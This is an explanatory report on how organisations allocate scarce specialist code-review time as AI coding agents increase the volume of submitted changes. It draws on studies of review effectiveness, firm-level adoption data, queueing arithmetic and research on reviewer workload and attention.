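# Allocating Expert Review Across Large Volumes of AI-Generated Code Changes

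## What code review does and why expert time is scarce

In code review, someone other than the author examines an edit to a program, usually before the edit takes effect. Companies and open-source projects keep the text of their programs in a shared codebase. A proposed edit to the codebase is called a change (a "pull request" on the code-hosting site GitHub, a "diff" at Meta), and accepting it is called merging. When people wrote nearly all changes, typing speed roughly limited how much there was to review. Coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps and can submit the result, have removed that limit, and changes now arrive faster than experienced engineers can read them. An organisation that uses agents therefore has to do triage, which means deciding how much review each change gets, from whom and in what order.

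### One change, from submission to release

Suppose a company's website makes customers log in again every 30 minutes, and customers complain. An engineer asks a coding agent to make login sessions last 12 hours. The agent finds the setting for session length in the codebase, changes it, updates the test that expected 30 minutes, and submits the two-line change with a description.

Automated checks, also called continuous integration, run first. These are tests, builds (attempts to assemble the whole program) and code analysis that run without a person. They all pass, including the edited test, but that test only confirms that the number is now the one the agent put there. Next, an AI reviewer, a system that comments on a change or recommends accepting or rejecting it, flags an error in the help page, and the agent corrects it.

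A person then reviews the change. Google requires this for almost every change and splits it into three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that she can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks that the code follows the language's conventions. One reviewer often gives all three approvals, and an author who is an owner and holds the qualification needs only the first.

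GitHub has a simpler version, in which a project keeps a file that matches parts of the codebase to named people or teams. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the site automatically requests reviews from these owners, and administrators can require an owner's approval before merging. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends this requirement in *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners* so that people with the right expertise review changed files.

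It does so only if the ownership file routes the change to the right person. In the example, the session length is set in a general file of time limits owned by a platform team. The platform engineer sees a correct two-line edit and approves it, but she does not know how login works internally. When a customer logs in, the server issues a token, a string that the browser presents with every later request, and the server accepts that token until it expires. Nobody can cancel a token early, so only the 30-minute limit stopped a thief with a stolen token from using the account all day.

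A security engineer who had worked on login would probably notice this within a minute. But she sees the change only if a person or a rule sends it to her for security review, a separate check for whether attackers could exploit it. Otherwise engineers merge the change and begin a staged release, turning on the new version for perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, while watching for errors. Longer sessions cause no errors, so the staged release doesn't reveal the problem. Engineers revert (undo) the change only if the problem later causes a production incident, a failure in a live system serious enough to record and investigate.

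### What developers want from review and what they get

Most people would say code review is for catching defects like the token problem. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, checked that belief at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 engineers as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers. Improving code in ways that don't affect correctness, such as making it easier to read, came next, at 39% and 31%.

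The other motives matter more than their ranking suggests. About 17% of programmers ranked finding better solutions first, which requires judging design and intent, such as whether sessions should last twelve hours at all and whether this is the right place to set that. All but one of the interviewees talked about learning from reviews. Managers also wanted transparency, so that nobody could secretly slip in a change. Google cares more about whether other engineers can understand a change than whether it is correct, and values the review as a permanent record of what people asked and who agreed. That record makes someone accountable, and when an agent writes the change, the approver may be the only person named in it.

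The comments were rather different from the motives. Bacchelli and Bird classified 165 of the 570 comments (29%) as code improvements and 78 (14%) as defects, only the fourth most common category. Of those 78, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a missed corner case, and five concerned security, less than 1% of all comments. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) similarly report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that about 15% of comments point to a possible defect and at least half are about long-term maintainability. They also worked at Microsoft, so their finding is weak independent confirmation.

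These percentages measure shares of comments, not of defects caught, and a single comment about the token could be worth more than hundreds about variable names. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out any bug that a reviewer reported in a single comment and the author fixed without replying. Their interviews are consistent with the counts, though. Some engineers admitted that they look only for obvious bugs in code outside their own area, and others complained that colleagues pick on formatting because it is easy.

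Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough to find anything deeper. Programmers said finding defects requires more understanding than any other purpose of review, and interviewees said the hardest part was working out why someone had made the change. They asked the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. Working out the reason is harder when an agent wrote the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, point out that the developer's instructions to the agent usually do not appear alongside the code. The reviewer can still ask the developer, but the developer may not have read the code.

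### What makes a reviewer a specialist

A competent general reviewer can tell whether code matches its description, whether the tests are adequate and whether a colleague could maintain it. A specialist knows things that few others know about the affected code or about a type of risk, such as security or data migration (moving stored records from one format or system to another). In the session example, the difference between them is that the specialist knows one fact about tokens, which does not appear in the two changed lines.

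Developers believe the gap is real. In the Microsoft survey, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Czerwonka and colleagues came closer to measuring the gap. Change authors judged only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the codebase. The figure was about 67% by a reviewer's third review of the same code, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

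Such fast learning seems to count against the idea that expertise takes months. Turzo and Bosu, working outside Microsoft, found that coding experience went with more useful reviews, but they found no significant link between usefulness and experience with the particular files. Both results, however, concern usefulness across all comments, and most comments are not about serious defects. An engineer could reach average usefulness after four reviews without knowing that nobody can cancel a token.

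That kind of knowledge takes longer to acquire. It is largely knowledge of past incidents, abandoned designs and things other teams quietly depend on, and engineers mostly pick it up by being there when something breaks. Even ordinary familiarity with a large product tends to take a new hire most of a year. Expertise in one area also transfers badly to another. Someone who knows login thoroughly is close to a beginner in the billing database, so a company cannot cover a shortage of billing reviewers by borrowing engineers from login. Similarly, a security engineer who knows every common attack still has to learn how each service handles its tokens.

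A shortage of experts can also make itself worse. Google's *Knowledge Sharing* describes teams in which knowledge and responsibility keep going to the people who already have expertise, while newcomers are left to learn slowly on their own. Sending every login change to the one person who understands login is sensible in the short term, but it makes the team more dependent on her over time. If she also writes the login code, or directs the agent that writes it, nobody else can review it properly.

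Review is only part of a specialist's job. Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours a week spent reviewing other people's changes. The figure predates coding agents, but it gives a sense of scale. Any further hours of review take time away from designing systems, handling incidents or training new specialists.

### Three kinds of AI authorship

A rule that reserves specialists for AI-written code would treat at least three different situations alike. With autocomplete, a tool suggests the next few words or lines as a person types, and the person accepts or ignores each suggestion. An agent can also carry out a whole task while a person watches, corrects it and perhaps edits the result before submitting it. Or an agent can work alone, starting from a bug report and submitting a finished change that no person has read.

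Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, similarly distinguish tools by the size of the work they do. Autocomplete produces lines of code, assistants that answer a request produce functions or files, and agents produce entire features. The size of the work does not show how closely anyone supervised it. Robbes and colleagues describe how the same agent can require one developer's approval before each sensitive step and run unattended for another. This supervision is what matters to a reviewer, because it determines whether anyone has understood the change before it reaches her.

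The reviewer often cannot tell whether an agent wrote a change. A change consists of one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with a recorded author. Some agents commit under their own accounts. Others commit through the developer's account and add a line naming themselves as co-author, so a commit listed under a human author may contain agent-written code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) notes that Claude Code does this by default. The agent Aider can add a tag to the developer's author name, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used these tags to trace 25,215 commits by 355 developers. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), configuration files can switch off all of these traces.

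Commit records can miss most AI authorship. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models translated a long mathematical proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The models produced all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) listed an agent as author or co-author. The omissions were unintentional. Early on, the agents ran on developers' machines and used the accounts already set up there. Agents can also review code under a person's account, so a human name on an approval doesn't prove that a human read the change.

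Guessing from the code whether an agent wrote it works poorly. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signatures and trained detectors on what was left. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's commit as more likely to be AI-written about 86% of the time. But agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at that rate no more than a third of the commits a detector flagged were agents' work. The true figure may be somewhat better. The team had to count every commit without a recognised AI signature or a known bot account as human, so some of the flagged commits counted as human could be unsigned agent work.

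Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a change of 95 files and 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no signature, and neither outsiders nor a detector could determine who was right.

So authorship is a weak basis for triage. A signature can show that an agent took part, but not whether a person supervised it, and a missing signature shows very little. The code that a change touches is at least visible.

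### The allocation problem

As a plausible example, suppose four security specialists each spend six hours a week on review. That gives them 24 hours in total, enough for 48 careful reviews at half an hour each. If 600 changes arrive that week, they can review 8% of them. Reviewing all 600 would take 50 specialists.

Suppose six of the 600 changes would do serious harm. If the specialists pick at random and never miss a problem in what they read, they stop about one harmful change every two weeks, while five or six get past them every week. To catch all six, they would need a selection in which one change in eight is harmful, compared with one in a hundred overall. They could review more than 48 changes by reading faster, but they would notice less. The only other way to catch more is to select better which changes they read.

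Let *p* be the probability that a change does harm if merged, *c* the loss it would then cause, *r* the probability that a given specialist would stop a harmful change if she read it, and *t* the hours she needs to review it. Her review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *c* × *r* and takes *t* hours. The organisation wants the set of reviews that prevents the most expected loss within the *H* hours available. A reasonable shortcut is to do the reviews in descending order of *p* × *c* × *r* / *t*, the expected loss prevented per hour.

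If the session change has a 5% chance of causing a $200,000 incident, and a login specialist would spot the problem 80% of the time with half an hour of reading, her review is worth $16,000 an hour. A 40-file tidying of internal tools might have a 20% chance of causing a $5,000 problem, which a reviewer would notice 40% of the time with four hours of reading, so that review is worth $100 an hour. The larger change is four times as likely to go wrong but still belongs far down the specialist's list. The choice of reviewer matters too. If the platform engineer reviewed the session change instead, with a 5% chance of spotting the problem, the review would be worth only $1,000 an hour.

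In practice, the organisation doesn't have these numbers. The session change looks like any other edit to a time limit, and nearly all such edits are harmless. The people best placed to estimate *p* are the specialists whose time the estimate is supposed to save. The organisation learns that a change was harmful only later, when it causes an incident, or never learns at all.

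## How AI-written code has changed the volume of review work

The 600 changes a week in that example are invented. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports that commits and pushes reached new highs this year, but those totals don't show how much of the growth came from agents or how much of it reached a reviewer. Surveys are slightly more informative. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Half said that changes submitted per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. Two teams of economists have better evidence, because they used activity logs and tried to estimate what would have happened without the tools.

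### What happened at firms that adopted agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records combine code submissions, calendars, HR data, AI tool use and entries in Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them resolved, normally once the code is running in the live product. Chen and Stratton could therefore follow work from the first lines of code to release and see when each firm began using agents.

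Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in October. By September, weekly submissions have risen from 100 to 140 at the first firm and from 100 to 115 at the second. The estimated effect of agents is then 25 submissions rather than 40, because the other 15 would probably have come anyway. The design combines many such comparisons.

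The estimate is right only if early adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way as late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots happen to take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible for most firms, but the argument fails for a firm that rushes these steps because it has a big product to build. The design also can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of anything else a firm changed in the same months.

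The figures changed between two versions of the paper. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version, summarised in Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), covers 445 million events at 655 firms up to August 2026. In the table, the August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article whose figures for code and submissions match the paper's.

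| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms), from Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +35% | +38.6% |
| Jira tasks resolved | No significant increase | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The columns describe different firms and periods, so the differences between them are not a trend. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but the November estimate (last row) is above that limit. This could be because agents had improved or because the set of firms had changed. "More code, no more finished work" was a fair summary of the August version but is now probably too strong. Submissions still grew much faster than finished work, and on the November figures, each submitted change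 accounts for about 16% less finished work than before (1.137 divided by 1.357).

In the August version, Chen and Stratton checked whether tasks had grown, which would mean that the same number of resolved tasks represented more work. They trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time. The extra load seems to have come specifically with agents, since autocomplete and chat assistants raised submissions by only 5%, which was not statistically significant.

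Firms responded by moving people to review. In the November version, labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and review took 58.5% longer once it had started. Woodruff takes this to mean that the typical firm now reviews changes more closely. The labour figures don't really support that, because 43.4% more labour spread over 35.7% more changes is only about 6% more per change. If each change had taken 58.5% more of a reviewer's attention, review labour would have more than doubled. Much of the added time is probably spent waiting for the author to revise the change or for a reviewer who is working through several others.

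Even so, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimate was a slight decrease. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to the extra submissions by approving them without reading, but he withdrew the claim on this evidence. He now describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load. He also notes that bug reports are very different from production incidents, on which the paper has no data, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most. Bugs are also reported only if somebody notices them, which is unlikely with a flaw like the one in the login change.

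### Why waiting times rise faster than workload

Review time can grow faster than the number of submissions even if reviewers work exactly as before. Suppose a reviewer can complete 10 reviews a day on average. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With 8 arrivals a day, a change takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a day, on average. With 9.6 arrivals, it takes 1/0.4, or two and a half days. A 20% increase in work has made changes take five times as long, although the reviewer can still finish more in a day than arrives. At 8 arrivals, a fifth of her review time is free, so she can catch up after a busy morning. At 9.6, she has almost no free time, so a backlog from Monday may last until Thursday.

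The formula assumes that one reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, that submissions arrive independently, and that review lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that conditions stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. Real submissions come in bursts, especially when one developer runs several agents at once, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Reviewers may also speed up when the queue is long, which makes waits shorter.

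Revisions add a second effect. Let *r* be the share of reviews that end with the reviewer asking for a revision, after which the change comes back for another review. Each new change then needs 1 + *r* + *r*² + … reviews on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − *r*). The reviewer's real load is therefore

load = arrivals / (1 − *r*).

According to Pipeline Mag, reviewers in the August version asked for revisions on 13% of changes before agents were adopted, and adoption raised that rate by 12 percentage points, to 25%. With 8 new changes a day, reviewers would have to do 9.2 reviews a day at the 13% rate and 10.7 at the 25% rate. If they can do only 10, the backlog grows by about half a change a day, even though the number of new changes hasn't increased. These figures assume that a second review takes as long as the first and is equally likely to end in another request for revisions. Second reviews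 are often quicker, so 10.7 is probably somewhat high.

Review waits grow much more when submissions and revisions both increase than when only one does. Consider a reviewer with the same capacity of 10 reviews a day who starts with 6 new changes a day and a 13% revision rate. The average change spends 0.37 days in her queue, counting repeat reviews but not the time its author spends on fixes. Raising submissions by 23%, as in the August version, increases this to 0.76 days. Raising the revision rate to 25% instead increases it to 0.67 days. With both increases, it is 8.3 days.

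Actual review times rose by about half, so these firms must either have had more slack than the reviewer in the example or have added capacity. She would need about 23% more capacity to hold the increase to 49%. In the August version, the share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14%, which at least suggests that firms were adding capacity on a similar scale.

Who can do the extra reviews also matters. In the November version, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Suppose five specialists can each complete 2 reviews a day, and 8 changes arrive a day. If any specialist can take any change, the average change is finished in about 0.8 days. If each change has to go to the one specialist who knows that code, there are five separate queues with 1.6 arrivals a day each, and the average is 1/(2 − 1.6), or 2.5 days. Total capacity and work are the same in both cases, but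 with separate queues the billing specialist can be idle while login changes pile up.

### From code written to software released

The second team of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), studied individual developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been poor controls because many who appear not to use AI probably use it privately. However, the estimate can also include the effects of anything else that changed during the year. As a check, the team ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also found that adopters and controls had followed similar trends before adoption.

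The gains shrank at nearly every step from writing code to releasing it. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They edited 3.9 times as many files, made 2.8 times as many commits and submitted 2.5 times as many changes. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

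Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks such as reviewing changes and launching apps, but their figures can't show how much of it is due to review. Most of the drop, from 17.3 to 2.5, comes before anyone has submitted a change. If all those lines had gone into submitted changes, the average change would also be about seven times as long. At Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, code and submissions grew at similar rates, and the size of a change stayed nearly the same. Much of the difference is probably because public GitHub has many personal projects, whose owners can add code without asking anyone. The Jellyfish figures are the better guide to the workload of reviewers inside companies.

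Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It ranges from zero, where the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, to infinity, where either can replace the other completely. A value of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions, so neither input easily replaces the other.

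The standard formula for such a relationship makes this concrete. Let *A* be the work arriving from AI and *H* the human effort available to deal with it. If both matter equally, which is an assumption for this illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

An elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent −3, which is 1 − 1/0.25. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying *A* by ten raises it by 26%, which is almost the most that increasing *A* alone can achieve. With an elasticity of 1, doubling *A* would raise output by 41%, and further increases in *A* could raise output without limit.

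The 0.25 describes the shrinkage but isn't separate evidence for its cause, because Demirer and colleagues obtained it by fitting their model to the same falling series of gains. The figure covers human effort at every stage, including decisions about what to release, and would change if AI took over more of those stages. Demirer and colleagues also found a further loss after release. New apps have become more common in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, with little change in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Some of the extra code may not have been worth much, in which case faster review would not have made it useful.

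Chen and Stratton simulated how slow review would affect software output over five years. In the November version, as Woodruff reports it, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The projection depends on assumptions about tools that change every few months, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a finance director would still notice the gap between them.

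Woodruff worries about how companies will try to close that gap. They could make changes smaller and easier to understand. They could also raise the threshold for automatic approval (merging under a set policy without prior human review) or set speed targets for reviewers. All of these reduce the time to approval, so a company that tracks only this number can't tell whether its engineers have become better at understanding changes or have stopped trying to understand them.

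### Very large changes at Salesforce

Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the volume of code at Salesforce, a business-software company, rose by about 30% and that changes regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Engineers finished their tasks sooner, but changes took longer to get through review, and the delay grew every quarter. The time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off and in some cases fell. Appajodu and Boyapati conclude that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes.

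That is believable, because a reviewer who spends half an hour on 1,000 lines has less than two seconds for each. The lines are also harder to follow than a long change by a careful colleague might be, because an agent's change often mixes server code, settings, tests and screens that customers see. The reviewer goes through these file by file and has to work out how they relate. However, a reviewer can sensibly skim repetitive edits, so a flat review time doesn't prove neglect. Appajodu and Boyapati don't give the number of serious defects that got through in large changes before and after the increase, which would be better evidence. Their article also introduces Prizm, a review tool that Salesforce built in response, so they had some reason to stress how badly the old process was failing.

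Salesforce's very large changes can be consistent with the Jellyfish data, in which the size of a change did not grow significantly, because a single firm can differ widely from an average over 718 firms. But the review problem at Salesforce is partly due to the size of changes, which a count of submissions does not measure. If the same number of changes contains thirty per cent more code, the arrival rate in the queue formula stays the same, but capacity falls because each review takes longer.

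### More changes, poorer drafts or stricter rules

The simplest explanation for slower review is that there is more to review, and the queue arithmetic shows that even a modest increase in submissions could lengthen the wait. But higher volume doesn't explain why reviewers send back nearly twice the share of changes, since a longer queue gives them good reason to ask for fewer revisions.

Poorer drafts could explain the extra revisions. Pipeline Mag favours this explanation because changes needed more repair even though they did not get bigger. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) adds some support from a large software company, where reviewers complained about the number and size of changes and about authors taking too little responsibility for what they submit.

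The 35% increase in comments is weaker evidence of poorer drafts if it includes comments by AI reviewers. According to Pipeline Mag, AI reviewers were writing 23.3% of all review comments in the Jellyfish data by March 2026. Suppose that people used to write all 100 comments on a given number of changes, and that the same number of changes now gets 135. If AI reviewers write 23.3% of the 135, people write about 104, barely more than before. Most of the increase could then reflect the spread of AI reviewers, and the case for poorer drafts would rest mainly on the revisions.

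More recent data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks for other firms, again point to volume. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), draws on more than 22 million check runs in August 2026. The success rate on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures sooner. Yet most teams were not delivering faster, and the number of check runs on unmerged work had risen by 40% since the first quarter. So drafts may have improved during 2026 while unfinished work kept accumulating. Passing the checks is weak evidence of quality, though, since the session-length change also passed its checks.

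Stricter rules are the hardest explanation to rule out. Pipeline Mag recounts Chen and Stratton's interview with a junior engineer whose company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. A rule like this lengthens the wait because fewer people can approve a change. It can also raise the revision rate even if the code is no worse, because a senior engineer who has just dealt with an outage will probably send back changes that a colleague would have approved.

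That interview is one of 21, and it doesn't show how many firms have such a rule. If the rules were the main cause, most of the delay should come before a reviewer starts. In the November version, the wait and the active review grew by almost the same percentage. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because stricter reviewers would also lengthen the active review.

Volume is certainly part of the cause but can't be all of it. The doubling of revisions must also reflect worse drafts or higher standards, and the Jellyfish averages don't separate the two. One way to separate them would be to have the same specialists review changes from before and after adoption to the same standard, with dates and other clues removed. If they asked for more revisions on the later changes, that would show the drafts had got worse. Another would be to look at changes that people wrote without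 agents in the same weeks. A general rise in standards should increase the revision rate on those too, whereas worse agent drafts should not. Such changes are hard to identify, though, because commit records miss so much AI authorship.

A company can investigate its own queue more easily because it knows when it changed its approval rules. If revisions jumped in the week that senior approval became compulsory, and the agents and their users stayed the same, poorer drafts probably didn't cause the jump. If revisions had already been rising for months, the rule can't have started the rise, and the company should look at what its agents submit before it asks specialists for more hours.

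## How workload affects reviewers' judgement

Extra hours of review help only if the specialist still notices problems during them. The formula for what a review is worth treated *r*, the probability that a specialist would stop a harmful change if she read it, as fixed, but it probably varies. It may fall because the change is too long for her to follow, she has too many to read that day, her attention fades over time, or she stops expecting to find anything because serious defects are rare. Researchers have tested some of these effects on code reviewers, but some of the best-known figures come from studies of people watching dials or searching pictures.

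### What reviewers report

In the *Level Up!* study mentioned earlier, Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill asked reviewers directly about the extra load. They don't name the company they studied, but three work at Microsoft and Newman was an intern there. Newman interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each. She recruited 17 by working down a list of the most active reviewers in two large codebases, and added seven mainly to cover uses of AI that the earlier interviews had missed.

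For the survey, the team randomly sampled 50,000 people who had recently commented on code and emailed 28,130 of them in July and August 2026. They received 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

| Reviewers' experience | Happens at least half the time | Worse since AI-assisted coding | Better |
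|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Hard to keep up with the volume and pace | Not asked this way | 56% | 22% |
| Mentally drained by review | Not asked this way | 56% | 24% |
| Short of patience and focus for review | Not asked this way | 53% | 19% |

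In the last two rows, the columns show who agreed and who disagreed that things had got worse. Most of the before-and-after figures come from only about 240 to 320 people, because the team split the questions among respondents to keep the survey short. People unhappy with review may have been more likely to answer, although the most overloaded people may not have had time.

47% of respondents said descriptions lacking context had become less common, while 20% said they had become more common. Their complaints about size and pressure are more believable because they didn't blame AI for everything. The interviewees, whom Newman had mostly chosen for their heavy review load, were gloomier than the survey respondents about authors who ignore comments and repeat mistakes. Specialists with long queues may therefore be worse off than the average respondent. However, the survey did not count missed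 defects, and reviewers who feel less thorough haven't necessarily missed more of them.

### Too much code in one change

The evidence is strongest for the effect of change size. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. Reviewers saw 31 lines for the small change, and 233 and 490 for the large ones. The researchers had planted extra defects, so they knew how many there were to find.

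Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Those averages depend on which defects the team planted, so the team also compared a single type, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers caught this 76% of the time in the small change and 32% to 40% in a large one. Size and complexity are likelier causes of the gap than tiredness. Although the small change always came first, reviewers caught the swapped values about as often in their second large review as in their first.

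One possible reason is that large changes overload working memory, which holds information while a person is using it. Baum and colleagues gave 45 of the developers a memory test. Scores correlated modestly (0.24, where 1 is perfect) with finding defects that require combining several parts of the code, and essentially not at all with finding other defects. However, larger changes did not reduce the performance of developers with low scores significantly more than that of developers with high scores. The team therefore couldn't tell whether the large changes had overloaded reviewers or reviewers had just put in less effort than the changes needed.

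Even an excellent working memory would not reveal the session-length flaw to a reviewer who didn't know how the tokens work.

Files near the end of a change also get less attention. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 changes in 138 open-source Java projects and found fewer comments on later files, even after allowing for the number of lines edited. Comments show where reviewers were active, but *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that activity is different from effectiveness.

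Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment that directly measured how often reviewers found defects. They asked 106 people to review a change of five files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. When the file with a mishandled boundary case came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. They report this as 64% lower odds, which is correct but easy to misread as a 64% lower chance. The other defect was also found more often when its file came first, but the difference was smaller (52% against 43%) and could easily be chance.

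The whole change was under 300 lines, which few teams would call large, but participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them thought the file order had made no difference to what they found.

Most review tools list files alphabetically. In a study that Bacchelli (2022) cites, reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews. So the name of the file that contains the session-length setting may affect how tired a specialist is when she reaches it.

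### Too many changes in a day

Daily load is harder to study than the length of a change, because an experimenter can't easily give someone a month's backlog. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, used records from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They searched 28,127 reviews from 2013 for bugs that the reviewers had missed. When a later bug fix removed or altered a line, an algorithm attributed the bug to the change that had last edited that line.

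By this method, 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced a bug. Review quality was related to the reviewer's workload and experience. This is direct evidence on workload, but it is hard to interpret because the reviewers with the longest queues are often the experts who get the hardest changes. The 54% also includes trivial bugs. Kononenko and colleagues left out the largest 5% of changes, those over 650 lines, so their results don't cover changes like the 1,000-line ones at Salesforce.

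A specialist with a growing queue can read each change faster or skip some. If she halves her time per change, she can read twice as many, and she will stop more harmful changes overall as long as *r* falls by less than half.

The experiment on change size gives a rough idea of how much *r* might fall. The line that Baum and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that someone who spent 30 minutes on all three reviews would find 6.8 of the 22 defects, and someone who spent 60 minutes would find 8.9. Half the time yields about three-quarters as many defects. This is weak evidence for faster reviews, because the comparison is between different people, and the fast ones may have been better reviewers. The first defects that people find are presumably also the easier ones. With the session-length change, *r* could fall almost to zero if the specialist approves it before asking how the server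 ends a session.

Most reviewers already choose where to focus their attention. Of the 616 people who answered this part of the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% had become more selective about what they look at within a change. About 40% prioritized their queue by importance or by where they could add the most, 36% assessed risk to decide how closely to read, and 30% narrowed the part of the codebase they cover, while 34% spent more time on review.

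The survey doesn't identify a best strategy. Newman and colleagues estimated the probability that a reviewer would rank each of eight strategies first. The estimates ranged from 9% to 16%, with overlapping margins of error, while chance alone would give 12.5% each. They also caution that a strategy doesn't necessarily work just because reviewers find it helpful.

Judging a change's risk by its author has also become less reliable. Reviewers used to read lightly when a colleague had a good record. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because a good record no longer shows that the author has thought about the code.

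The harm from rationing review depends partly on whether reviewers skip changes or approve them without much thought. In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) compared components of three open-source systems by how much review their changes had received and how many defects developers fixed in the six months after a release. They controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as size, complexity and earlier defects.

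McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues found that components with a smaller share of reviewed changes had more defects in three of the four releases they studied, but the share added much to the explanation of defect counts in only two. The amount of discussion during review was related to defect counts in all three systems. Components also tended to have more defects if many of their changes had no expert as author or reviewer. In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), they estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component and low participation with up to five.

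These are upper estimates of an association, and a component that nobody discusses may have other problems. They are still a good reason not to measure oversight by the share of changes reviewed. Reviewers covered at least 96% of changes in three of the four releases, so the amount of discussion can vary widely even when that share is high.

### Declining attention

Attention can also fade while someone works. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reporting the rare occasions when it took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

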